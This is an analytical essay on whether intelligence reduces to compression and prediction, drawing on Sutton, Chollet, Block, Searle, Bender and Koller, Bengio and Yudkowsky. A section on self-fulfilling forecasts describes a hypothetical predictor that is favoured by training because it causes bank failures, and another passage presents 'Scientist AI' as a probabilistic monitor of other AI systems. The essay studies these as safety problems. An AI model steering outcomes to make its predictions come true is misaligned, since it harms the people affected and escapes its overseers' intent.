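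Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge" unless it can test its ideas against reality. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have explained it in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results.

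A defender of compression could reply that a correct theory sometimes compresses old records better than the theories of the people who made them. The right laws of motion shorten a table of planetary positions even if the astronomer who compiled it believed in different laws. But this works only if the records contain the decisive measurements, and somebody has to think of making them. A compressor does better on ordinary prose about spirits when it reproduces the belief in spirits more faithfully.

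Silver and Sutton make a similar point about rewards. When an expert rates a cake recipe before anyone has baked it, an agent trained on the ratings can't discover a recipe that the expert would wrongly reject. If people instead eat the cake and report whether they enjoyed it, the reward measures the result of the agent's choice.

Their main evidence is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. This shows how far an agent can go beyond its human examples when it can test its own attempts. AlphaProof is weaker evidence about the physical world, which has no proof checker. Sutton made this distinction when Patel brought up more recent olympiad results, saying that mathematics is "more like standard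 planning", whereas the consequences of actions in the empirical world have to be learned.

Patel thinks text prediction provides a good starting point, because a pretrained model gets some answers right from the beginning, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. He also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that people have to begin by imitating their elders, since nobody could work out alone how to hunt and safely prepare a seal in the Arctic. Sutton accepted the point about seals but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. He rejected the idea of a starting point, arguing that an initial guess has to be a guess about the right thing to say, and that there is no right thing to say without a goal.

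Patel has the stronger mathematical argument, because adding a reward later supplies the missing standard. But his proposal still needs the reward and the practice, so it doesn't show that prediction alone is enough. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

### Whether planning is just computation

Sutton does see a role for prediction. Two of the four parts of the agent he described to Patel are predictors. One is a model of what each action will lead to, and the other estimates how well things will turn out in the long run. The remaining two parts keep track of the current situation and choose what to do.

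A defender of compression can reply that once an agent has the right model and has been given a goal, finding the best action is only a calculation. Hutter writes that decision theory "formally solves" the agent's problem if the true probabilities are known. AIXI's planner is the same short formula in every environment, so all of AIXI's information about a particular world is in the model. If building that model is compression, then all of the agent's learning is compression.

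The reply assumes a goal, which compression cannot supply. If every max in AIXI were changed to a min, the agent would keep the same model but, as Leike and Hutter observe, get the lowest possible Legg-Hutter score.

It also assumes the agent already has the right model. The agent in the room has a model that fits everything it has observed but is wrong about the door. Giving the agent the true probabilities would solve its problem, but only because someone else would have done the exploring.

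Even with a predictive model and a goal supplied, calculating what to do can be most of the difficulty. Legg and Hutter say that computing AIXI's expected rewards accurately would be infeasible in practice even if Kolmogorov complexity were computable. In chess, the rules are a complete model of what each move does to the board, and a beginner can learn them in an afternoon. But with about 30 legal moves in each position, looking just ten moves ahead means considering about 590 trillion sequences. A grandmaster avoids most of this search by judging at a glance who is likely to win. That judgement is a kind of prediction, but the goal of winning determined what was worth learning to predict.

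The reply is a good defence of the claim that intelligence requires compression, since an agent that can't predict the results of its actions can't plan. But accepting it means abandoning the stronger claim that intelligence is compression, because the agent also needs a goal, a search procedure and a source of the right data.

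## The objection that efficient learning matters more than compressing a fixed corpus

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill at chess suggests that a person can learn other things, because the person had to learn the game, but Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines. A chess program's skill may come from its programmers' knowledge, or from more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime, and neither is evidence that it could learn anything else. He also argues that acquiring skills efficiently conflicts with compressing past experience as far as possible.

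### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet says developers can "buy" skill for a system with prior knowledge or with data. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on knowledge that its programmers had written into it. As an example of using data, he imagines a program that stores situations from a video game together with a good action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar one in its memory. With enough examples, this program could master any video game, but the extra data would not improve its ability to handle anything unfamiliar.

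He therefore separates the system that learns from the program it produces. When a training procedure produces a neural network that plays one game, the network has the skill, but any intelligence belongs to the procedure. In his view, a program that an engineer writes to solve one kind of IQ-test puzzle is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it, whereas the engineer could go on to solve other puzzles.

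### Skill gained for the information used

Chollet's measure of intelligence is an average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much the evaluator values each one. Schematically, each task contributes the expected value of

(skill × generalization) / (priors + experience).

Skill is the system's average score on new situations from the task. Chollet defines the other three quantities using Kolmogorov complexity. The solution to a task is the shortest program that performs it well enough. A system's priors are the fraction of the solution's length saved by starting from the untrained system. Its experience is the relevant information it receives in training and has not yet absorbed, again as a fraction of the solution's length. Irrelevant knowledge and repetition of what the system already knows barely count against it.

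Generalization difficulty compares the solution with the shortest program that handles all the training examples perfectly, which I'll call the training rule:

generalization difficulty = K(solution | training rule) / K(solution)

K(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a when given b as input. The difficulty is 0 if the training rule already works in new situations and 1 if it is no help. Chollet's wording describes the fraction of the solution that the training rule explains, but his formula gives the fraction it leaves unexplained. The full measure also includes the untrained system as an input, so developers get no credit for difficulties they solved in advance.

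Suppose the solution is 1,000 bits long and the untrained system supplies 200 of them. The training examples contain the other 800, but the training rule keeps only 300 of those, so the difficulty is 500/1,000. The table compares three systems that end up with the same skill: one that absorbs everything the first time, one that has to see everything twice, and one whose developers built in the solution.

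| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Solution built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The case against the shortest program

In that example, the training data contained 800 useful bits, and the shortest rule that fitted the data left out 500 of them. This illustrates Chollet's objection that the shortest rule keeps only the information needed for past situations and may drop something that a future situation requires. He writes that "being prepared for future uncertainty has a cost", which works against making behaviour as compact as possible. By his definition, a system that always produced the simplest program consistent with its data could do well only at tasks with zero generalization difficulty.

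His example uses points on a line, each labelled True or False. A program trains on two of them, −0.75 (False) and 0.15 (True), and then has to label −0.1, which is True. One of the shortest programs that fit the training points is "x > 0", which gets the new point wrong. A longer nearest-neighbour program stores both training points and copies the label of the closer one. Since −0.1 is 0.25 from 0.15 and 0.65 from −0.75, this program correctly labels it True.

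This proves that the shortest program can fail, but not that a longer one is usually safer. Suppose the numbers are temperatures in degrees Celsius, and the label is True if pure water is normally liquid at that temperature. The two training points have the same labels as before, but the correct label for −0.1 is now False, so the short rule succeeds and the nearest-neighbour program fails. We therefore can't decide which program to trust from the training points alone.

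In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet applied the argument to the Hutter Prize. He said he used to believe that cognition is compression and still found the idea beautiful, but now regarded compression as only one of cognition's tools. He asked Fridman to imagine the shortest program that would have made the best decisions throughout a child's first ten years. He argued that this program would be no use for the next seventy. Children play, explore and remember a great deal that seems useless at the time, because some of it may matter later.

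He also compared intelligence to investing. Someone who compressed the past twenty years of share prices into the best trading strategy would conclude that you should buy Apple, and perhaps Tesla for the last few years. A sensible investor holds a balanced portfolio instead, because the next twenty years may be different.

### Keeping the data and the alternatives

A defender of compression can reply that Chollet has compressed the wrong thing, because his shortest program reproduces the best decisions, while a lossless archive has to reproduce the data. An archive of the child's ten years would include every game and every useless fact, and an archive of share prices would include all the companies that did badly. In the Hutter Prize FAQ, Hutter similarly writes that storing apparent noise "allows future reconsideration". His example is typing errors that swap y and z, which depend on the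 keyboard layout and therefore on the writer's country. Such errors probably correlate with the kind of article, and correcting them would remove that evidence.

This answers the objection that compression destroys information, but Chollet wants a system to do more than keep information. A system could store both of his training points and still answer "x > 0".

Solomonoff induction does better here because it keeps every program that fits the data. Suppose "x > 0" takes 10 bits to write and "x > −0.3" takes 14. (The longer rule gives the same labels as the nearest-neighbour program, because −0.3 is halfway between the training points.) The shorter rule then has 16 times the weight. If these were the only candidates, the mixture would give True a probability of 1/17 for the new point, and would lose 4.1 bits when True was correct. That label would rule out "x > 0", so the mixture would then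 predict with the other rule. A system that had kept only the shortest program would have to search again, using data it might no longer have.

The mixture therefore resembles the balanced portfolio that Chollet recommends. Hutter's error bound also covers computable sequences whose patterns change. But the mixture still gives most of its weight to short programs, so it can be badly wrong the first time something new happens, and a limit on total errors doesn't rule out a single disastrous one. Chollet's objection succeeds against a system that commits to its single shortest program, but against Solomonoff's mixture it shows only that hedging can be too weak.

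Chollet still seems to link short models with generalization. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of a later interview, his research lab is looking for the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, on the MDL principle that this model is the most likely to generalize. If the summary is accurate, this fits awkwardly with his 2019 paper, unless he objects to compressing behaviour but not to compressing data.

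### What slow learning costs in bits

A defender of compression can also point to sequential coding, in which a learner that improves slowly produces a longer code. How much longer depends on the data.

Chollet compares a fast learner that needs ten steps of training with a slow one that needs a hundred. Suppose both predict a sequence of yes-or-no labels that follow some rule. Until a learner finds the rule, it gives each label a probability of 1/2, so encoding the label takes 1 bit. Afterwards it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and encoding takes about 0.0145 bits. Both learners would score the same on a test at the end of training, but the fast learner would have the shorter total code length.

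| Sequence | Fast learner (bits) | Slow learner (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labels, one rule | 24 | 113 |
| 1,000,000 labels, one rule | 14,509 | 14,598 |
| 1,000,000 labels, a new rule every 100 | about 113,000 | 1,000,000 |

Over 1,000 labels, the slow learner's code is more than four times as long as the fast learner's. Over a million labels with the same rule, it is only 89 bits longer, or 0.6% of the total. Another learner could take 1,000 labels to find the rule, then give the correct labels a probability of 0.991, and need about 14,030 bits, fewer than either of the others. On a long sequence, a small gain in final accuracy can outweigh learning a hundred times more slowly.

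Learning speed matters far more when the rule changes every 100 labels. The fast learner can use each rule for 90 labels, while the slow learner finds each rule just as it stops applying and so compresses nothing. Sequential coding rewards efficient learning to the extent that new things to learn keep appearing in the data.

Hutter claims that sequential compression "subsumes" continual learning, transfer learning, few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples) and several other branches of machine learning. He argues that a compressor isn't limited to one kind of regularity, and that the ultimate compressor would find every regularity and so match any specialized learner. This is reasonable as a claim about an ideal compressor, because a system has to learn each task from few examples to compress thousands of short, unrelated tasks well.

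A score on one file, however, depends on the mix of tasks in that file. Compressing Wikipedia requires some quick learning, since an article on an obscure village introduces names that a compressor has to learn within a few paragraphs. But English spelling and grammar stay the same throughout the gigabyte, so a compressor can learn them slowly and still score well.

### Prior knowledge, choice of tasks and novelty

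The prize's rules partly meet Chollet's demand to control for prior knowledge. Contestants have to count the size of the decompressor, so nobody can win by hiding a language model with billions of parameters, or Wikipedia itself, inside the program. Hutter also refuses to let contestants use a database of background knowledge without counting its size. Chollet's formula also counts prior knowledge against a system, but only the part that is relevant to the task.

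The prize's penalty for built-in knowledge is small, though. A typical decompressor takes less than 100 kilobytes, under 0.1% of the record total, and developers can test ideas on the file before submitting. A rule that takes a kilobyte to write and saves a megabyte improves the result, even if a person discovered it. Hutter expects most progress to come from compressors that learn such rules from the data. He doesn't object to tuning to this file, which he describes as tailoring towards better-than-human performance in human environments. ARC Prize, the organization that now runs Chollet's tests, is stricter. It argues in *ARC-AGI Series* that when a system has task-specific knowledge that people lack, its score measures "the developer's cleverness".

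Prior knowledge also distorts comparisons with people. Shannon's subjects had been reading English for years before they guessed the next letter of a text, and his estimates did not account for that experience. A compressor has to learn English from the file, and anything its developers build in counts toward its compressed size. Comparing the prize record with Shannon's estimates may therefore show whether people or compressors predict text better, but it does not show which learn faster.

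Chollet addresses this by choosing tasks for which people and machines can start with similar knowledge. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of grid puzzles, each with a few worked examples of a rule. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small numbers can be added and compared. Compression may still be a good way to solve them, and *MADIL* (2025) describes a solver based on minimum description length (MDL).

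Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet more deeply about which tasks to test. Legg and Hutter score an agent across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Chollet rejects any such absolute scale because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialized. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. He therefore thinks that tests should cover tasks that matter to people and use human performance as the reference. Compressing an encyclopedia tests only one kind of task, even though encyclopedias matter to people.

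Of Chollet's requirements, novelty is the hardest for a fixed public file to meet, because he wants tasks that the system's developers didn't anticipate. Keeping the file secret would help, but Hutter distrusts secret tests because nobody can be sure that one hasn't leaked. The proposal to score compressors on future Wikipedia edits would largely satisfy both. Developers couldn't tune a system to those edits in advance, and sequential coding would still measure how quickly the system learned from them.

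### Problems with Chollet's own formula

Chollet's alternative also has mathematical problems. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that Chollet proves no theorems about his definition, and argues that the formalism is unsound in one respect. Chollet relies on the fact that changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. But generalization difficulty is a ratio of two complexities, and adding a constant to both can change the ratio greatly. In Gurevich's example, one language gives a task a difficulty of 1/100. Another language adds a million bits to both complexities, so the difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1.

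A language like that is as unnatural as the machines that Leike and Hutter used against AIXI, and Gurevich accepts that one could in principle choose a language with little built-in information. But much smaller constants also matter when the programs are short. Adding 100 bits to each complexity would turn a ratio of 1/100 into 101/200, or about a half. The Hutter Prize is much less vulnerable because its record is about 886 million bits, so a million extra bits would change it by only about 0.1%.

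Gurevich also notes that no program can estimate Kolmogorov complexity to within any fixed number of bits. Compressors give only upper bounds, and upper bounds on two complexities don't bound their ratio. So although anyone can measure the size of an archive, there is no general way to calculate how much generalization a task requires.

Gurevich regards this mathematics as useful for inspiration, but doesn't think the approach depends on it. He doubts that all of intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently, but finds it hard to deny that doing so is a sign of intelligence. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant was more sceptical when Gurevich asked him about Chollet's model, and wanted to know what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to.

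Chollet wanted a definition of intelligence that would lead to better tests, and said he was not trying to give the one true definition. People can build such tests without the formula. A puzzle can be new to everyone who attempts it and come with only a few examples, even if nobody has calculated its generalization difficulty.

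## The objection that a predictor can lack understanding and goals

Some critics think a system could predict perfectly and still understand nothing of what it predicts. A separate claim is that a perfect predictor could have no preferences about what happens. Some AI safety researchers would regard that lack of preferences as an advantage. Philosophers have argued about understanding mostly through thought experiments about machines.

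### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with it and tries to tell whether it is a person. A huge team of programmers first lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies make sense. They might base those replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further message from the judge, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far.

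This machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge might type, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He says an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

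The same example works against the claim that accurate prediction is enough for intelligence. The table could store, for each possible beginning of a conversation, the probability of every sentence Aunt Bertha might type next. The machine would then predict her replies with the lowest log loss any system could achieve. It would also meet the condition in Mahoney's argument, which requires only correct probabilities, however the machine gets them.

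*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its processing, shows its lack of intelligence. This would help the prediction view only if the fault appeared in the machine's words, but a table of correct probabilities makes no mistakes in its words.

### Excluding the table by its size

A compression theorist can give an easier answer by pointing to the table's absurd length. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That makes 10^1500 possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He also describes a smaller version that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, this version still needs about 10^750 branches. Under the minimum description length principle, the table's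 own length counts against it, and that length far exceeds the number of bits the table saves in encoding the conversation.

Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, proposed that besides passing the Turing test, a machine should need a compressed representation of the subject it is talking about, which a lookup table lacks. They called a later version of the paper "non-behavioural" because the extended test depends on what is inside the machine. But *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests*, which Dowe co-wrote, denies that intelligence can be defined simply as the ability to compress.

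Block anticipated a similar amendment, which would exclude methods whose resource needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He replied that an impossibly large machine is still a counterexample to a definition, and that anyone who adopts the amendment concedes his main point by setting a condition on how the machine works inside. But a compression theorist can accept that point, because measuring a model's length already involves looking inside it.

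He also argued that the ban is either too weak or too strong. If a machine only has to postpone exponential growth long enough to finish the test, some cleverly reduced table might qualify. If a machine must avoid exponential growth altogether, people might fail too, because our own methods may work only for problems of the size we normally meet.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, defends a version of the ban that applies to storage. He counts a machine as intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He thinks this is a precise way of saying that the machine hasn't memorised its replies. He argues that a Turing test can provide evidence that a machine meets this condition, given weak assumptions about what is physically possible.

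Part of his argument is statistical. If a system can handle fewer than half of all possible questions, the chance that it will handle more than three quarters of 1,000 random questions is at most about 1 in 10^27. A table with one branch for each of the universe's roughly 10^80 particles would cover only one in 10^670 of the branches in the example above, so it would almost certainly fail. Real judges don't choose questions at random, though, so a table of common questions would do better against them.

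### Whether shortness supplies what the table lacks

Block says the table lacks "richness" of information processing. He can't define this, but suggests that it may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. Limiting a program's length encourages something like that. A table of all the sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, and if one is missing, the lookup procedure can't work it out. The method taught in schools is much shorter because it reuses the same 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length.

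Still, a limit on the length of the shortest description wouldn't exclude Block's table. Suppose a compact program could reply as Aunt Bertha would. A slightly longer program could run it on every possible conversation, store all the replies, and then only look them up. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on the time and memory a program uses, so the lookup machine would have nearly the same complexity as the compact program. Excluding the table requires a limit on how much the machine stores while it runs, such as Shieber's.

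Block also describes machines that he argues would not think, even though they might meet a storage limit. One predicts what you will type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. Another uses a description of your psychology to work out your answer to each question. Because each solves the same equations repeatedly, a longer conversation need not require a larger machine. Block admits that he has only sketched this part of his case, and Shieber reports that Block later said one of its claims went too far. These machines are much less obviously unintelligent than the table. If a machine works through every step of someone's reasoning, its processing at least depends on the question in the same way the person's reasoning does.

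A length limit therefore rules out the clearest example of prediction without intelligence and explains what was wrong with it, but it doesn't prove that every compact predictor understands.

### Symbols and the things they stand for

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese. The man follows the rules for matching and copying symbols, and sends back answers that a native speaker could have written. Searle argues that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because the computer has nothing that the man lacks.

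The rulebook could instead contain instructions for calculating the probability of the next Chinese character, and the man would then be an excellent predictor who understood none of the text. A shorter rulebook wouldn't make him understand it either. According to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, Dowe and Hajek responded to Searle by requiring that the machine be able to learn. But the man could follow rules for learning too.

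If Searle's argument works, however, it applies to a program that plans, explores and pursues a goal as much as to one that only predicts, so critics who want to add those things to prediction can't rely on it. The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system could understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare the system to a team that answers questions by teletype for weeks while members sleep or leave. We can assess the team's abilities as a whole, although they note that this doesn't show the team has a mind.

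The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone, because meaning connects words to something outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns well enough to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. The octopus manages small talk, but when a bear attacks A and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller argue that when the octopus seems to make sense, A is supplying the meaning.

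Unlike the man in Searle's room, the octopus is eventually found out, because it fails to predict the useful advice B would have sent. Defenders of the prediction view can therefore say that the octopus was not a good enough predictor. They can also say that it had too little text. Two islanders' messages may never mention bears or weapons, but a large library describes both and relates them to thousands of other things. Chatbots now give usable answers to questions like A's, which is evidence against the practical form of the argument. However, many chatbots also learn from images and from people's ratings, and Bender and Koller could still say that the reader supplies the meaning.

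### Kepler and the stenographer

The September 2026 draft *Why We Care About Understanding* says that a system understands a subject if it has an internal model of how the subject's parts relate, and that model helps it predict and compress data about the subject. On this account, compression is a result of understanding, and the paper calls it the "representational shadow" of understanding.

The paper's main example is the astronomer Tycho Brahe's record of the planets' positions. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of these observations into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the record by abbreviating recurring words. Kepler's laws predict where Venus will be tomorrow, while the shorthand only helps shorten other texts written the same way. The paper concludes that compression alone "underdetermines what is understood", because the regularities it uses may be in the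 planets' motion or in the notation.

The stenographer can even get the better score, as some invented figures show. Suppose the record has 10,000 entries, each with 100 bits of words and 40 bits of numbers. Shorthand reduces the words to 10 bits per entry, and Kepler's laws reduce the numbers to 10 bits per entry, which record the remaining errors. The table leaves out the small number of bits needed to state the laws and the abbreviations.

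| Method | Bits per entry | Whole record |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 140 | 1,400,000 |
| Kepler's laws only | 110 | 1,100,000 |
| Shorthand only | 50 | 500,000 |
| Both | 20 | 200,000 |

The shorthand alone, which requires no knowledge of astronomy, produces a file less than half as long as Kepler's laws do. But the stenographer can't get from 50 bits to 20 without finding some pattern in the numbers. The example supports the claim that an extremely good compressor would have to capture the planets' motion, but it also shows why a better compression score need not mean a better grasp of the subject. Testing the system on future positions, or on the same positions in a different notation, would show whether it had learned how the planets move or only a shorter way to write the numbers.

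Regularities in notation can also be worth understanding. The paper mentions that in logic, "and", "or" and "not" can all be defined from a single connective meaning "not both". We learn something about logic from this, and it shortens the list of basic symbols, but ordinary reasoning is harder to write using only that connective. For example, "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)". Whether a short description is illuminating depends on what someone wants to understand or do with it.

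The paper adds that people value models as short as Kepler's laws because they have limited memories and need to demonstrate what they know and teach it to others. Training a system only for accurate prediction doesn't favor short models in this way, and can produce what the paper calls "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to explain. On this account, a neural network may understand something even if it is hard to explain. Searle would reject the definition, since the man in the room could calculate with Kepler's laws without knowing that they concerned planets. For someone who accepts it, the question is which regularities a predictor has learned, and experiments on a network's internal workings can help answer that.

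### Why a score for accuracy favours no outcome

Sutton argued that next-token prediction isn't a goal because it doesn't change the world. The arithmetic of log loss supports part of his claim. Suppose a candidate has a 30% chance of winning an election. Forecasting 30% gives an average loss of 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for forecasting 50% and 1.10 bits for forecasting 10%. The accurate forecast has the lowest average loss, and these losses are the same whether the candidate would govern well or terribly. If the forecast can't affect the election, a predictor scored this way has no reason to favour either result.

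*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes deliberately designing AI to predict without having goals of its own. The proposed "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain observations and another that uses the theories to answer questions. Both would express their uncertainty as probabilities. The system would be trained to explain the world, rather than to act in it or to imitate or please people. Scientists could use it in their research, and it could also check other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm. People would still have to decide what counts as harm and how high a probability is acceptable.

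However, a low log loss wouldn't prove that such a system had no goals. A system with goals might get the same score because predicting accurately served those goals.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

The election example assumed that the forecast couldn't affect the result. Suppose instead that a trusted system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this week. If the forecast is below 50%, most customers leave their money in the bank, and 10% of banks like this one fail. If it is 50% or more, customers rush to withdraw their money, and 99% fail.

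| Published forecast | Banks that then fail | Average loss per bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 30% | 10% | 0.64 bits |
| 70% | 99% | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 99% | 0.08 bits |

A forecast of either 10% or 99% is exactly right once the system has published it. Both forecasts are also stable. If the developers retrain the system on the observed results, a forecast of 30% will move to 10%, and a forecast of 70% will move to 99%. This retraining fits the forecast to what happened and doesn't reward the system for having caused it, so the final forecast depends on the initial one.

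The result is different if the developers try several versions on real banks and keep the one with the lowest loss. Over 100 banks, the version that forecasts a 10% chance of failure loses about 47 bits, and the version that forecasts 99% loses about 8. The developers would keep the second version, which causes 99 failures instead of 10, although nobody asked for a system that causes bank failures. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy could favour the same version if the system tried both forecasts and learned from the results.

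A predictor would favour whatever is easiest to predict if its output affected the world and its training rewarded that effect. If 20% of banks failed after it forecast a panic and 1% failed otherwise, it would get the lowest loss by keeping customers calm. The same incentive would lead an agent to choose a room where little changes. Compressing a fixed file meets neither condition, so the incentive does not arise there.

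Scientist AI would face the bank problem too, since there are two correct answers and accuracy alone doesn't determine which to publish. One remedy is to ask for the probability that the bank would fail if nobody saw the forecast, and to score the system only on forecasts that stay sealed. It then can't improve its score by influencing customers. If customers stay calm when the forecast is unpublished, the only correct answer is 10%, and it remains correct after publication.

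Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. A sealed forecast that a road will be jammed may be accurate, but if drivers see it and take another route, the road will be clear. Someone who wants to know what will happen after publication has to ask what would follow from publishing each possible forecast and then choose one to publish, and that choice is an action with consequences.

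## The reply that a good enough predictor must model agents and causes

Defenders of the prediction view think its critics underestimate what it takes to predict text well. Their argument has three premises:

1. People with beliefs and aims write text, and they live in a world where events have causes.
2. Those beliefs, aims and causes leave regularities in the text, and a predictor that misses any of them has a higher log loss than one that uses them.
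3. A predictor can use these regularities only by representing the beliefs, aims and causes behind them.

They conclude that a predictor close enough to the lowest possible loss must represent agents and causes.

### Missing words and the last page of a mystery

In the Hutter Prize FAQ, Hutter illustrates the second premise with a Wikipedia passage about HTML and XML, two formats for documents. He removes twelve words and considers what a reader would need to know to restore them. A program that only matches strings could fill two gaps just before "documents" with "HTML" and "XML", because those words come just before "documents" earlier in the passage. Restoring "represented" requires some knowledge of grammar. Another missing word is the number of types of something, which a reader can work out by counting the two types listed afterward. Only someone who knows about markup languages is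 likely to guess "SGML".

In the counting example, a predictor that reads from left to right reaches the number before the list, so it can't count the items to predict the number. But once it has read "two", it can expect a second item and then the end of the list, so knowing how to count still saves bits later in the passage.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the example of a detective novel in a conversation with NVIDIA's founder Jensen Huang, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the culprit. To predict the name well, a reader has to understand the plot and the clues. Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network learns about people's "hopes, dreams and motivations" by predicting text accurately. In Patel's 2023 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he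 argued that people's thoughts and feelings help produce the statistics of text, so a network could deduce those thoughts and feelings from next-token prediction.

### When predicting is harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text can demand more than writing it did. ("GPT" is OpenAI's name for its language models.) His argument challenges the assumption, which some people make, that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. One of his examples is a list of entries, each giving the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as 8,051, 83, 97. The writer only has to choose two primes and multiply them, but the predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can multiply them in an instant,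 but no known method could factor the product in a reasonable time. A predictor that can't factor it incurs a loss of almost 1,000 bits on the first prime. If the writer had put the primes first, the predictor would only have needed to multiply them.

The same asymmetry occurs in ordinary text. Scientists write down results after seeing them, whereas a predictor has to anticipate them from the description of the experiment. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a doctor, who can wait for a test result before recording it, while a predictor has to guess it from the symptoms. Yudkowsky also argues that you can make a mistake without knowing you're about to, but someone predicting you has to know which mistake you'll make. An actress who plays you by correctly guessing your errors isn't necessarily as error-prone as you.

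Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs are training on a task "harder than being an actual human". Commenters objected that this compares near-perfect prediction of text with adequate human performance. People could face an impossible prediction task too, such as predicting every signal from their own retinas, and they live well enough without mastering it. Yudkowsky endorsed a milder reading, on which predicting text is like playing chess or calculating digits of π. People don't do these things perfectly, so training can keep rewarding improvement beyond the human level, though this doesn't show how far any particular model will improve.

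Even a perfect predictor wouldn't know everything, because the lowest loss comes from matching what people are likely to write. According to *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), some people expected a good enough model to complete "The solution to alignment is:" with a good answer to the problem of making AI do what people intend. But the people who have written those words so far haven't had a solution. Sutskever suggested to Patel that one could instead ask what a person with far greater mental ability would do, and let the model extrapolate from ordinary people. That might work, but there is no text by such a person to score the answer against, so a low loss on existing text can't guarantee that it will.

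### One model and many authors

If a model learns about the people who wrote its training text, it has to learn about millions of people who disagree with one another. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model can infer what the person who wrote a particular text believes and wants, and that this inference affects what it predicts.

Andreas tested this on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and contains only statements that author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without author labels. By the fifth token, a simple classifier given only the network's internal state could identify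 the type of author 98% of the time.

If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and each statement is one token, that is about as well as anyone could do. An O-type author draws from each set half the time, so one O-type article in 16 begins with five statements from the same set and looks like the work of an A-type or B-type author. A perfect reasoner would misidentify those articles, which are one in 48 of the total, and get the other 98% right.

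Under the same assumptions, log loss rewards the network for identifying the author. After five statements from the A set, the odds are 32 to 1 that the author is A-type rather than O-type, so the next statement will come from the A set with probability 65/66. A predictor that ignored authorship would assign that a probability of 1/2 and incur almost one extra bit of loss per such statement on average.

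When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. But the network as a whole held neither set of beliefs, and its articles contradicted one another. Andreas therefore says it clearly isn't an agent with something to communicate, although it can act like one of the authors.

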